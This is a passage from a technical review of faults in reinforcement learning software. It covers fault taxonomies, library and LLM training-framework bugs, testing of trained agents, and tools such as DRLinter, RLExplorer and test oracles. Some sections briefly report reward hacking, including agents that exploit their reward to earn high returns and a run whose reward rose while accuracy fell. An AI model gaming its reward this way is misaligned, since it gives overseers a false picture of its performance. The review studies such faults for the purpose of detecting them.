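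Three more types of fault concern the size of the rewards. Without scaling, very large rewards can change the network's weights drastically, and very small ones can hardly change them at all. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number fixes this without changing the ranking of policies. Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a fixed limit, is less safe because a large reward may end up equal to a smaller one.

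Unnecessary normalisation is the opposite mistake. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. If a program subtracts the average reward from each reward, every reward becomes zero and nothing trains the agent to keep the pole balanced.

The remaining type of fault in this set is applying wrappers in the wrong order. Wrappers are layers of code that developers often put around an environment to alter what passes through them. If one wrapper rescales the observations before another changes the reward, the second may work badly. For example, a reward wrapper that checks whether a car's speed is above 60 would fail if it received a rescaled speed of 1.2.

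The last type is a badly chosen discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a per cent of its value, while at 0.99 it keeps 60 per cent. Setting γ too high can also cause problems. Morovati and colleagues describe a developer whose loss kept rising because, according to the accepted answer, the discount factor was 1, which gave all future rewards the same weight as immediate ones.

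### What became of the earlier types

The later taxonomy includes six of the 11 types from the earlier one. Five have the same names in both: missing exploration, missing reset or close, wrong update rule, wrong network update and suboptimal update frequency. Thomas and colleagues renamed the sixth from suboptimal exploration rate to suboptimal exploration decay, because the underlying problem was how fast exploration falls.

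The types that disappeared are missing environment steps, missing terminal states, wrong gradients and the two output-layer faults. Thomas and colleagues give five possible reasons for dropping a type:

- It only affects people who write the algorithm themselves.
- It is a general deep-learning fault.
- It is a general coding error.
- The posts behind it asked how to do something and didn't describe a fault.
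- The posts had nothing to do with code for the agent.

They don't say which reason applies to which type, but a library normally calculates the gradients and builds the output layer, so the first reason probably explains those cases. The last two reasons are criticisms of the earlier study, because they imply that some of its 27 faults were not faults in an agent's program. The new taxonomy still covers the missing terminal state in effect, since it includes two faults in how programs set or check the flag that ends an episode.

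The move to library users also helps to explain why faults in reward design began to appear. Someone who uses Stable-Baselines3 doesn't write the code that updates the target network, but still has to write the reward function for a new task, which is one of the main places left to make a mistake.

Even so, the new category only partly covers reward-specification faults. Badly weighted terms, behaviour the reward doesn't cover and a non-zero final potential can all make the reward function prefer the wrong policy, but sparse and badly scaled rewards usually don't. Reward hacking is not among the eight types, probably because people ask for help when the return stays low, and an agent that exploits its reward has a high return. Thomas and colleagues also kept only Stack Exchange posts that contained code, which would exclude posts that described strange behaviour only in words.

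Adding a category for reward faults has had limited effect on tools so far. Thomas and colleagues proposed three reward faults to plant in programs as a check on test quality, but they implemented only a changed discount factor because the other two need custom code for each environment. They ran no survey, so there are no ratings of reward faults to compare with the 63 per cent for missing exploration.

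### Faults that never become a report

Both teams required Stack Overflow questions to have an accepted answer, which excludes unsolved problems but also many solved ones. Nikanjam and colleagues checked 207 of the 1,743 questions they had excluded and found that 32 per cent had a correct answer that the asker never marked as accepted. If that share holds for the rest, they excluded about 560 correctly answered questions, more than the 329 they kept.

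Developers don't post about everything that goes wrong. Humbatova and colleagues collected faults from posts and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Of the 92 most specific fault types in their taxonomy, 27 came only from the interviews. They suggest that developers use forums to ask about code and seldom raise problems with training or model design there. Both reinforcement learning taxonomies are based only on written posts, so they probably miss similar faults.

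Faults in the libraries are also missing. Nikanjam and colleagues excluded them, and Thomas and colleagues assumed that developers were using reliable implementations. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It compared five PPO implementations on Atari games. With three of them, half of the trials reached superhuman scores, but with RLlib and Tianshou fewer than 15 per cent did. The paper takes this as strong evidence of critical bugs in those two.

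Mining developers' reports can't reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. Gou and Lu found such a fault in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. In one mode, that version omitted the first reward of nearly every episode from its statistics.

A more damaging fault affected published research on language models. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced it to DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many chips. To save memory, a program can split a batch of examples into parts, add up the gradients from all of them and then update the model. From September 2024, one memory-saving setting in DeepSpeed passed on only the gradients from the first part. Training continued without an error message, but the model learned less.

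The bug weakened supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Several papers had reported that new methods mixing the two stages beat the standard sequence, but their baselines were trained on the faulty code. Repairing this bug and a smaller one in OpenRLHF, a framework for training language models with reinforcement learning, raised the average score of the supervised stage from 48.3 to 54.0. The standard sequence then beat every mixed method that Limozin and colleagues evaluated on mathematics. They could confirm the fault because a separately written framework gave better results with the same recipe.

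### Training frameworks for language models

Neither taxonomy covers the frameworks that now train language models by reinforcement learning. Some bug studies examine the software beneath those frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* analysed 300 issue reports and their fixes from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Hugging Face Transformers. It found problems that are uncommon in ordinary deep learning, such as concurrency errors, where parallel processes interfere with one another, and errors in managing the large arrays of numbers that make up a model. These faults could occur whether or not the training uses a reward.

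*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) comes closer to a fault study of the reinforcement learning frameworks. Pan searched 7,075 discussion threads from seven frameworks for signs of 13 known training failures and read the opening posts of the 648 that matched. Only 48 reported a failure in an actual run. In 23 of the 48, training had collapsed or diverged and the user named no cause. Another 12 reported a mismatch between the probabilities used for generating text and those used for training.

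Language-model frameworks usually generate answers with one program, the sampler, and update the model with another. The two should give each word the same probability, but they calculate it differently, so their results can differ. PPO relies on the ratio between a word's new and old probabilities, so an error in either one distorts the update. The older taxonomies have no counterpart to this mismatch.

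In a bad case, the sampler runs the wrong model. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes seven failures in copying new weights from the trainer to the sampler. In one, the sampler kept using old scale factors to decode the new weights. The copying step reported success and every array had the right shape, but the model chose words almost at random and its accuracy was zero from the first step.

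User reports can differ widely from research priorities. Pan found sparse reward in the abstracts of 218 papers proposing new training methods but in none of the threads. Users may meet the problem without knowing its name, since an agent that never earns a reward looks like one that doesn't learn. Reward hacking was not one of the 13 failures in the search, so its absence from the results is weak evidence about how often it happens.

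Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, do include it. They drew up 16 fault types from earlier research and planted them in training runs on an arithmetic task. The types fall into five families:

- The reward is inflated, suppressed or exploited.
- The model's text is empty, repetitive, too short or too long.
- Updates are too large or nearly absent, or the model stops exploring too early.
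- The program credits the wrong actions or estimates their value badly.
- Tools fail, observations arrive corrupted or episodes end at the wrong point.

The last three families resemble the older groups for network updates, exploration and the environment. The second family is new and mostly describes symptoms. A model might repeat itself because of a bad reward, a faulty update or too little exploration, and a developer would still have to find out which. Zhang and colleagues chose the fault types and planted them, so their benchmark also can't show which ones developers encounter.

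Companies often use closed systems for large-scale training, and outsiders can't read those systems' bug reports. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) warns that its findings may not apply to such systems. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that only four named one of the seven public frameworks. Seven of the other models were trained on in-house systems.

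Some practitioners publish records of their own failures. Verma (2026) organises *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models on one or a few chips, around the runs that failed. Its catalogue has separate chapters for failures caused by the reward and for pitfalls in the frameworks. In one reported run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

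## Why does testing research put functional faults first?

Developers mostly report broken training code and rewards that are hard to learn from, but researchers who test trained agents concentrate on other problems. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies from 2013 to May 2025 and found that most work concerns single agents, robustness and safety. The field is young, and 57 per cent of the papers date from 2023 and 2024.

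The review lists eleven main gaps. For example, researchers have rarely validated their testing methods in real applications, and goals such as fairness and generalisation lack specialised tests. It also lists four challenges, including underdeveloped test oracles, a reliance on simple tasks, and definitions of failure specific to reinforcement learning, which make faults harder to identify. In a count of test environments that Lin and colleagues took from the review, 12 papers used Cart Pole, eight used Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and only four used the driving simulator CARLA.

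Some researchers do test for low returns. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* evaluates both safety and performance. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) describe AgentFuzz, a tool that labels an episode as failed when its return is below a preset threshold.

Zolfagharian and colleagues argue most directly for putting functional faults first. They argue that these faults are more serious, that a high return can hide them, and that earlier work had concentrated on adversarial attacks. Two other reasons seem likely from how researchers set up their tests. Testers can clearly tell whether an agent has broken a safety rule, and they usually receive the agent after somebody else has chosen its reward.

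### Severity

Zolfagharian and colleagues call functional faults "more critical" and leave reward faults to later work. They don't argue the point at length, but their examples make it plausible, because a driverless car that ignores a stop sign is more worrying than one that arrives an hour late.

The ranking is less convincing in their Cart-Pole experiment. They count a functional fault when the cart leaves the track, because this could cause damage. If the pole tips over, they treat the episode as normal, even though the task is to keep the pole upright. Their trained agent lasted 124 of 200 steps on average, so it often failed at the task, but their search ignores every episode in which the pole fell and the cart stayed on the track. If the pole were a load on a crane, dropping it could be worse than leaving the track.

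### Can the return reveal a failure?

The highway car that crashed at step 120 still earned a good return, which hid the collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that a penalty for unsafe actions may not help, because an episode can incur the penalty and still earn an acceptable return. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* includes a planted fault of this kind in a data-centre cooling controller. The controller keeps switching its settings back and forth, which lowers the energy use that the reward measures at each moment but breaks temperature limits over several steps.

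However, the most popular test environments are poorly suited to checking this argument. Lin and colleagues mapped the returns of 10,000 random tests in each of Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, and the failed tests had the lowest returns. In Cart Pole this follows from the definitions. An episode earns one point per step and passes if it lasts 500 steps. Every failed episode ends sooner and earns less, so a tester could find all the failures by sorting the episodes by return.

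The return was less reliable as a guide to which test to try next. In Cart Pole, a search can't use the return to choose between the tied passes. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings earned low returns, which could mislead a search. In Mountain Car, passing tests with low returns surrounded the failures, which helps a search guided by reward. MDPFuzz, a tool that searches this way, needed 96 tests on average to find its first failure in Mountain Car, while random testing needed 2,177. But MDPFuzz had already run 2,000 passing tests as preparation, so in total it needed almost as many tests as random testing. In Cart Pole, it needed 2,341 tests and random testing only 492.

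Searching separately for functional faults is therefore more useful in some tasks than in others. Even Zolfagharian and colleagues' tool, STARLA, uses low return as one of its three guides. They expect functional faults to be more likely in low-return episodes if the reward function is well designed.

### A clear verdict

Functional faults also attract researchers because a program can often recognise them. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (2024) reports that people still judge most tests of reinforcement learning programs. A safety rule can replace the human judge. Betten and colleagues use a safety violation as their example of what an oracle might check, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists translated safety properties among the usual sources of oracles. A program can easily check whether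 a car has hit something, but somebody has to choose a threshold before it can check whether the return is too low.

This difference is smaller than it seems, because a threshold, once chosen, also gives a yes-or-no result, and safety rules contain chosen numbers too, such as the 2.4 units from the centre at which the cart leaves the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues stop a Cart-Pole episode after 200 steps and Lin and colleagues after 500, so an agent that can balance the pole for 300 steps completes the first task but fails the second.

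A pass/fail verdict alone also makes it harder to search for failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't show how close a passing test came to failing. They therefore search for low returns, then use the verdict to pick out the failures.

Testers also have to exclude tests that are impossible to pass. Kang and colleagues count a failed test only if a second, independently trained policy can complete it. In their driving tests, the second policy failed 2.5 per cent of random tests, so this check may discard some failures that a better policy would have avoided.

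### Finished agents and earlier tests

When a supplier keeps an agent's internals private, the tester probably also takes the reward function as given. Zolfagharian and colleagues discuss such agents but don't draw this conclusion.

Lin and colleagues check that the hardest tests in their range are solvable, then attribute every failure to incorrect actions by the agent. The check rules out impossible tests, but a badly designed reward could still have taught the agent those actions. Limited access therefore helps explain why testers neglect reward-specification faults, but it explains their neglect of reward faults less well. A tester who can run the agent in its training simulator can usually add up the rewards as easily as count collisions.

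Earlier reliance on adversarial attacks, which alter the states an agent meets in order to mislead it, also helps explain the focus on functional faults. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that most earlier testing used these attacks, which often produce unrealistic states and measure robustness instead of compliance with requirements. Some earlier work did test compliance. The 2023 review by Mazouni and colleagues describes a 2018 method by Ghosh and colleagues that expressed safety properties as constraints and searched for environment settings in which the agent would break them. This method needed no access to the inside of the policy or the simulator, while other early methods required the network's weights or a formal model of the task, which testers often don't have.

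The criticism of adversarial attacks is a good reason to test agents in realistic conditions. Testers can look for both functional and reward faults in the same realistic episodes, so the criticism doesn't justify prioritizing functional faults over reward faults.

### The same task with different failures

Papers also disagree about which events count as failures, even in the same task.

| Task | Paper | What counts as a failure |
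|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Zolfagharian and colleagues | The car crosses the left border |
| Mountain Car | Kang and colleagues | The car doesn't reach the goal within 200 steps |
| Cart Pole | Zolfagharian and colleagues | The cart leaves the track |
| Cart Pole | Lin and colleagues | The cart leaves the track or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees |
| Driving in CARLA | Kang and colleagues | The car collides or doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps |

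If the Mountain Car agent stayed in the valley for all 200 steps, Kang and colleagues would record a crash, their word for any failure, while Zolfagharian and colleagues would record no functional fault. If the car went over the left border, Zolfagharian and colleagues would record a fault, but Kang and colleagues' definition of a crash doesn't include the border. Kang and colleagues say they follow the settings of earlier work, including the STARLA paper, yet they define failure differently.

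Their definition is nearly equivalent to a threshold on the return. The usual Mountain Car reward is −1 per step, so a car that runs out of time gets a return of −200 and a car that arrives sooner gets a higher one. Setting τ, the threshold for a reward fault, at −200 would classify runs the same way, except when the car arrives on the last step.

The driving test combines two kinds of failure under one label. A collision is a functional fault, while late arrival is Zolfagharian and colleagues' example of a reward fault. A tool that finds 100 late cars scores the same as one that finds 100 collisions, so the total doesn't show which tool is better at finding dangerous behaviour.

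### Requirements can be wrong too

A requirement is also a specification, and it can be as incomplete as a reward function. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the requirement "no collisions", and the Cart-Pole requirement about the track doesn't cover whether the pole stays upright.

The best defence is that the agent doesn't train on the requirement, so training doesn't push it to exploit gaps in the requirement. The requirement can then serve as an independent check on the reward function. This defence weakens if developers retrain the agent on the failures they find, because the requirement then influences training. It also fails if the designers overlooked the same problem in both the reward and the requirement.

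Severity also depends on the application. For an agent that trades shares, the most serious failure may be a large loss, which appears directly in the return if the reward is profit. Later rewards can't undo physical harm, which is a good reason to test for collisions first in cars and robots, but that reason doesn't apply to trading. Developers could require that a trading agent never lose more than a certain amount. A larger loss would then count as a functional fault, although the requirement is effectively a threshold on the return.

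### Unfair teams

Some failures don't fit either category well. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) looks for episodes in which a team of agents divides its reward unfairly. In one example, a fleet of service robots completes every request safely and earns a high return, but one robot stays idle while the others do all the work.

Wang and Xie measure fairness with Jain's index. If agent i earns xᵢ in an episode and the team has N agents, the index is

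J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²)).

It is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything. For example, three robots might divide 15 points in these ways:

| Rewards | Team return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 7.5, 7.5, 0 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 15 | 0.33 |

An episode fails if the index is at or below a threshold. Wang and Xie used 0.67 for a food-gathering task and 0.80 for both a navigation task and a chase. They chose these values based on random runs so that failures would be clearly unfair but not too common.

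Their search resembles STARLA but looks for episodes with low fairness. It found 4,523 unfair episodes on average in the chase task with one of the two training algorithms, while random testing found 883 and STARLA found 202. STARLA found fewer than random testing in all six combinations of task and training algorithm, which suggests that a search built for one kind of failure may do badly at finding another.

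FairTest's exact advantage is uncertain, though. Wang and Xie say that every method had a budget of 18,000 episodes, but they also describe FairTest running 7,500 candidate episodes in each of three rounds, or 22,500 in total. In the food-gathering task, they report an average of 20,592 failures for FairTest with one algorithm, which is more than the stated budget.

Unfairness arguably becomes a functional fault once somebody writes fairness into the requirements. This works if a requirement can apply to a whole episode, since unfairness depends on the rewards each agent has accumulated and may not be visible in any single state. The tester still has to choose a threshold. The robots that earned 7.5, 7.5 and 0 fail at 0.67 but would pass if the threshold were 0.60.

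## How are faults in training code found?

Developers can check a training program before, during or after training. A check before training takes seconds but can't show how the agent learns. A check on the trained policy requires at least one full training run and often gives little indication of which line of code to change.

### Checking the code before training

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter, a static checker for programs that use DQN, and based its rules on their taxonomy of faults that developers introduce.

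DRLinter parses the source code into a graph. A node for the whole program connects to nodes for the environment and the DQN algorithm. The environment node connects to nodes for starting the environment, advancing it by a step and resetting it. The DQN node connects to nodes for the Q-network, the target network, exploration, and settings such as the batch size. The parser recognises these parts mainly by their library calls.

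Each fault has its own rule, which consists of a pattern that must be present, a pattern that must be absent, and a change to make to the graph if both conditions hold. For example, one rule covers programs that never advance the environment. If a program starts its environment and no step node follows, the rule attaches a node with a fault code. DRLinter applies the rules until none fits and then turns the attached codes into a report.

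The CartPole agent described earlier, which never explored, has a fault that such a rule can detect. Nothing in its program produces a random action, so the graph should have no exploration node. Nikanjam and colleagues don't print the rule for this fault, but it presumably reports the missing node. A bad exploration rate is harder to judge, because the node is present and the right rate depends on the task.

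DRLinter was tested on 21 faulty programs. To make 15 of these, one researcher wrote a correct DQN program for CartPole and another planted faults in it. DRLinter found the faults in all 15. The other six came from Stack Overflow. On these, DRLinter found 75 per cent of the actual faults (its recall), and every fault it reported was real (100 per cent precision).

These percentages are based on very few faults. The accepted answers for the six programs contain seven recommended fixes in total, and no whole number out of seven gives 75 per cent, so it is unclear how the researchers counted. All 21 programs were faulty, so the test doesn't show how often DRLinter would report a fault in a correct program.

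In one of the misses, DRLinter reported that a program that learned the game Pong explored at a bad rate, but it didn't report a fault in the activation functions of the program's network. The paper explains that DRLinter's graph doesn't describe the layers of the network. DRLinter also has no rule for wrongly calculated gradients, and it handles only DQN programs written with TensorFlow and OpenAI Gym. However, it runs in less than two seconds, so even a partial check takes little time compared with a wasted training run.

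### Tests that work for many agents

A rule that checks whether a program updates its Q-values can miss an update that uses the wrong formula. Ghaffari (2024) points out in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually have to write their own algorithms and applications, which makes such errors likely.

*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives a formal specification, a mathematical description of what a correct program should compute, for temporal-difference learning. Methods in this family estimate the value of an action from the reward that followed it and the estimated value of what came next. They include Q-learning, on which DQN is based, and SARSA.

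Q-learning and SARSA differ in one term. The target in Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the new state, while SARSA uses the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes there. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the two actions in the new state have Q-values of 10 and 4. If the agent explores and takes the second action, the targets are:

- Q-learning: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- SARSA: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

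If a programmer mistakenly computes SARSA's update target from the highest-valued next action instead of the action the agent takes next, the program will still run and may learn well, but it will no longer be SARSA. A test that compares the program's targets with those in the specification would find the mistake without training an agent.

Textbooks draw these updates as backup diagrams, which show which later states and actions contribute to an estimate. Varshosaz and colleagues turned the diagrams into a small formal language. An interpreter for this language computes what each update should be, so it serves as the test oracle for the real implementation.

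They also used property-based testing, in which the programmer states something that should be true for every input and a tool checks it on many random inputs. For the highway car, one property might be that no action leads from a valid state to an invalid one. Some properties should hold in any reinforcement learning problem, so the programmer doesn't need to write new tests for them for each agent.

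To measure how well the tests work, Varshosaz and colleagues made mutants, which are copies of the programs with a small fault planted in each. A test kills a mutant if the test fails when run on that mutant. For three quarters of the agents, the full set of tests killed 90 per cent of the mutants. The generic tests alone killed almost half of all mutants, with no extra work for the programmer. The remaining faults need tests written for the particular problem, since a generic test can't check, for example, whether a car travels the right distance before it stops.

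The generic tests apply only to problems modelled with symsim, the team's Scala library. A developer with an existing Python program would have to model the problem again in Scala, and could make new mistakes while translating it.

### Warning signs during training

Some faults are easier to recognise in the agent's behaviour than in the code. Bouchoucha and colleagues built RLExplorer, which attaches to a training program and monitors rewards, actions, states and network weights as it runs. It collects many signals automatically, and the developer passes it others, such as the exploration rate, by calling a function. When a check fails, RLExplorer prints a warning with the likely cause and a suggested action.

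| Signal | What triggers a warning | What it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | Its weights don't match the main network's when an update is due | A missing or mistimed update, or a mix-up between the networks |
| Q-value targets | They differ from what the formula gives | A wrong formula |
| Exploration rate | It doesn't fall steadily, or its rate of change is too high | A bad starting value or decay |
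| Randomness of the agent's choices | It stays level or rises early in training | Wrong targets or gradients, or an agent that has stopped exploring |
| The network's outputs for a fixed set of states | They change a lot between two successive updates | New experience that differs greatly from the old |
| Returns | They still fluctuate in the last fifth of training | A bad exploration rate |
| Episode length | Late episodes reach the step limit with a low return | A limit that is too low |
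| Values from the environment | Some are infinite or undefined | A badly designed environment or a missing end state |

Some checks run only in the first or last fifth of training, because behaviour that is normal at one stage can suggest a fault at another. For example, returns normally vary widely while the agent is exploring, but not once it should have settled on a policy.

Bouchoucha and colleagues set many of the thresholds by trial and error and with advice from experts. One check warns if the agent repeats an action more than ten times in an episode, since it may be stuck. Taken literally, this check would flag a highway car that correctly drives straight ahead for eleven steps. Developers can change the thresholds, but they need to know what is normal for their task.

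To test RLExplorer on real faults, Bouchoucha and colleagues searched 426 Stack Overflow posts and reproduced 11 programs from them, which contained 12 faults in total. RLExplorer diagnosed ten of the faults (83 per cent). It detected the missing exploration in the CartPole program and also warned that the agent's uncertainty was high and the randomness of its choices was abnormal, both of which fit the diagnosis.

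One of the two misses was the activation function fault in the Pong program, which DRLinter had also missed. RLExplorer missed it because the researchers had left such faults to tools that check ordinary neural networks, but like DRLinter, it found the program's exploration fault. The other miss was a wrongly calculated discounted reward in the only program that didn't use DQN. RLExplorer warned that this agent's uncertainty wasn't falling and that its return was far below the maximum, so the developer would have known that something was wrong but not what. The result therefore provides good evidence for DQN programs but very little about other algorithms.

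False alarms are harder to assess. RLExplorer issued warnings about problems that the Stack Overflow answers didn't mention, and the researchers judged by hand that these were related to the main fault. They didn't run it on a set of correct programs, which would have shown how often it warns when nothing is wrong. Monitoring lengthened the runs by 16 per cent on average.

Fifteen people with experience of reinforcement learning then tried RLExplorer on a CartPole program with five planted faults. The program started both networks with poor weights and biases, chose actions with the target network, never updated that network, and reduced exploration too fast. They had 15 minutes to find the faults by hand and then 10 more with RLExplorer. They found an average of 0.87 faults by hand, with six finding none, and an average of 3.13 more with RLExplorer.

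All participants used RLExplorer second, on a program they had already studied for 15 minutes, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. A control group that spent the last ten minutes without the tool would have shown how much. To save time, the researchers had also marked where the faults were, so the study measured how well participants could explain faults whose locations they already knew.

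### Oracles for whole training programs

DRLinter and RLExplorer need access to a program's internals. An oracle for a whole training program only needs to run it on chosen tasks and judge the result. Judging the result is difficult because most tasks have no single correct policy. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues give the example of two controllers that balance a pendulum. One takes 10 seconds and overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while the other takes 15 seconds but overshoots by only 5. Neither result proves that the program that trained the controller is faulty.

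*Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, by four of the same researchers, describes an oracle that makes up its own reward functions. The idea is that a correct program should make its agent follow the reward more and more closely during training, whatever the reward favours. The oracle works as follows:

1. Pick some states at random and an intended action for each of them. Do this ten times to get ten intended policies.
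2. Score each step of training from 0 to 1 for how close the agent's state is to the nearest chosen state, and again for how close its action is to the intended one. Multiply the two scores to get the step's compliance. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give a compliance of 0.4.
3. Train the program separately for each intended policy, with a reward that rises with compliance, and record the average compliance in each stretch of training.
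4. Fit a straight line to these averages. The program fails for that intended policy if the line slopes downwards, or if compliance levels off and then stays well below that level for five stretches in a row.
5. Report a bug if the program passes for fewer than seven of the ten intended policies.

The graded scores come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

The researchers tested this oracle on 56 faulty versions of the algorithms in Stable-Baselines3, and compared it with five people who viewed animations and learning curves of the agents. The oracle caught 19 of the faulty versions and the people caught 31. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, the oracle caught 9 of 36 versions and the people caught 23. In Mountain Car, the oracle caught 10 of 20 and the people caught 8. The researchers conclude that the oracle is better in complex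 environments, but a difference of two versions is weak support for this.

The oracle did worst on PPO, where it caught three faulty versions and missed 20. It probably misses many faults partly because the compliance line only has to avoid sloping downwards. A fault that makes an agent learn half as fast would still leave an upward slope. The paper's results table shows no false alarms on five correct versions, although its reported precision of 0.91 for Frozen Lake implies one.

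### Testing with a control problem

The later oracle by Zhang and colleagues sets a stricter standard, which it takes from control theory. Its tasks are linear systems, in which the state X, a list of numbers, changes according to

X(t+1) = AX(t) + BU(t).

U is the controller's action, and A and B are fixed matrices. For nearly all such systems it is possible to calculate a controller U = −KX that always brings the state back to zero. It is then also possible to calculate a matrix P for which the quantity

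V(X) = XᵀPX

falls at every step under that controller until the state reaches zero. V is known as a Lyapunov function and behaves rather like the energy of an object that is coming to rest.

Suppose, for example, that a system's state is a single number x that follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), so it grows by 20 per cent per step if left alone, and that V is x². The controller u = −0.7x halves the state at each step, which cuts V to a quarter. A weak controller, u = −0.1x, lets the state grow by 10 per cent, so V rises by 21 per cent. A controller that overreacts, u = −2.5x, also fails, because it reverses the state's sign and increases its magnitude by 30 per cent, which raises V by 69 per cent.

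Zhang and colleagues generate 20 stable systems at random and have the program train a controller for each. The reward is

exp(−V(X)) + α · exp(−‖X‖),

where ‖X‖ is the distance of the state from zero and α is a weight between 0 and 1. It is highest when the system is at rest, and it doesn't tell the program which action to take. After training, the oracle starts each controller from 800 random states, lets it act for a single step and counts how often V falls. A controller passes if V falls from a large enough share of these states, and the program passes if enough of the 20 controllers do.

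The tests covered 112 versions of three algorithms in Stable-Baselines3: A2C, PPO and TD3, which is related to Q-learning and handles continuous actions. Half of the versions had a planted fault. For comparison, three people judged recordings of trained agents in Mountain Car and Pendulum. The table gives three of the 15 oracle settings the researchers tried, all of which required 75 per cent of the controllers to pass.

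| Judge | Faulty versions caught, of 56 | Correct versions flagged, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| V must fall from 100% of states | 45 | 15 |
| V must fall from 97.5% of states | 36 | 2 |
| V must fall from 95% of states | 34 | 0 |
| People | 38 | 38 |

The strictest setting rejected every TD3 program, faulty or not, so its results for TD3 don't help to identify faults. It flagged all 15 faulty versions, and all 15 of its false alarms were also for TD3. The looser settings are more useful, since the last one caught 61 per cent of the faulty versions without any false alarms.

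However, the low false-alarm rates come from only three correct programs. Zhang and colleagues made 56 correct versions by copying the three library implementations and adding instructions that do nothing. These copies show how much the verdict varies between training runs, but not how often the oracle would wrongly flag a correct program written by somebody else. The researchers also have no general method for choosing the settings. They suggest trying a range of them, which requires a set of programs whose faults are already known.

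The people did no better than chance, partly because of the test's rules. Each version came with six recordings, and one abnormal recording was enough to label the version faulty. Someone who wrongly rejects 15 per cent of normal recordings would reject about 62 per cent of correct versions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts are generally unable to recognise faulty training code.

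The oracle needed up to 129 hours on a laptop for all 112 versions, or a little over an hour each. It can flag a program as probably faulty, but the developer still has to find the fault.

### Changing the data between environment and trainer

Both oracles assume that a fault in a program will affect what the agent learns. Gou and Lu tested this assumption for boundary faults, in which the environment or the trainer receives something different from what the other sent.

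In one study, the environment and the trainer ran as separate processes that took turns. On a single machine, the same random seed always produced the same run, so the researchers could compare a run with a planted fault to the same run without it.

Gou and Lu used PPO from Stable-Baselines3 to train agents on Pendulum, two simulated robots that learn to move (HalfCheetah and Hopper), and Pusher, a robot arm with seven joints that pushes an object to a goal. They planted 21 kinds of boundary fault, and two more on Hopper. Some replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, the value from the previous step, or a value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded values, cut actions to half their range, invented or removed the end of an episode, or skipped a step and made up its result.

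Each fault affected a single value in the whole run, 1 per cent of the values it could reach, or all of them. The Pendulum runs also included faults affecting 0.1 and 10 per cent. With three seeds for each combination, there were 900 runs in total.

The first two checks use the learning curve. The gain threshold requires the return to rise by a set amount (500 on Pendulum) during training. The seed-spread check raises an alarm if the final return is more than three standard deviations from the average final return of ten fault-free runs.

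The gain threshold missed most of the milder faults, and the seed-spread check did little better, catching at most 21 per cent of runs unless every value was wrong. Even when every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught only 33 to 48 per cent of runs, depending on the task. On Pendulum, for example, both checks missed a fault that delivered every reward one step late throughout training.

When every reward was replaced with zero, the logged return was the best possible on both Pusher and Pendulum. The gain threshold still caught these runs on Pendulum because the logged return never rose from zero.

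Gou and Lu then tested each trained policy for 50 episodes in a new environment without any faults. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. The other five were all on Pendulum, where the researchers had too few fault-free runs to rule out unlucky seeds as the cause.

### Why a good policy doesn't show that the run was correct

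The faults behind these 723 policies matter when researchers use the training runs to compare methods, because the comparison depends on an accurate record of each run. If the policy were the only product of training, it would be reasonable to disregard the faults, since the policies worked.

The log in Gymnasium 1.3 omitted the first reward of every episode. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose two methods both reach a true return of −200 on Pendulum, but the log for one of them omits first rewards, which average −5. That method appears to reach −195, and a paper could report the difference as an improvement. Testing the final policy more thoroughly wouldn't reveal why the log is wrong, because the fault isn't in the policy.

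A trained policy's performance is weak evidence of whether the run had a fault, because many different runs lead to good policies. PPO learns from thousands of steps, so a few wrong values usually have little lasting effect on the agent's performance. But in 888 of the 900 faulty runs, the final network weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed. On HalfCheetah, changing one value typically moved the final return by 85 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 146. A return 85 points lower than usual is therefore no reason to suspect a fault.

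The weights were unchanged in 12 runs only because the trainer didn't use the value that the fault had altered. All 12 runs were on Hopper, where the fault altered the last observation of an episode in which the robot fell. PPO in Stable-Baselines3 uses the last observation only if an episode reaches its time limit. A different trainer might have used it, so the same fault could have been harmful with no change to the link. Gou and Lu also warn that such faults may do more damage with replay buffers or on real robots, which they didn't test.

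### Comparing the records of both sides

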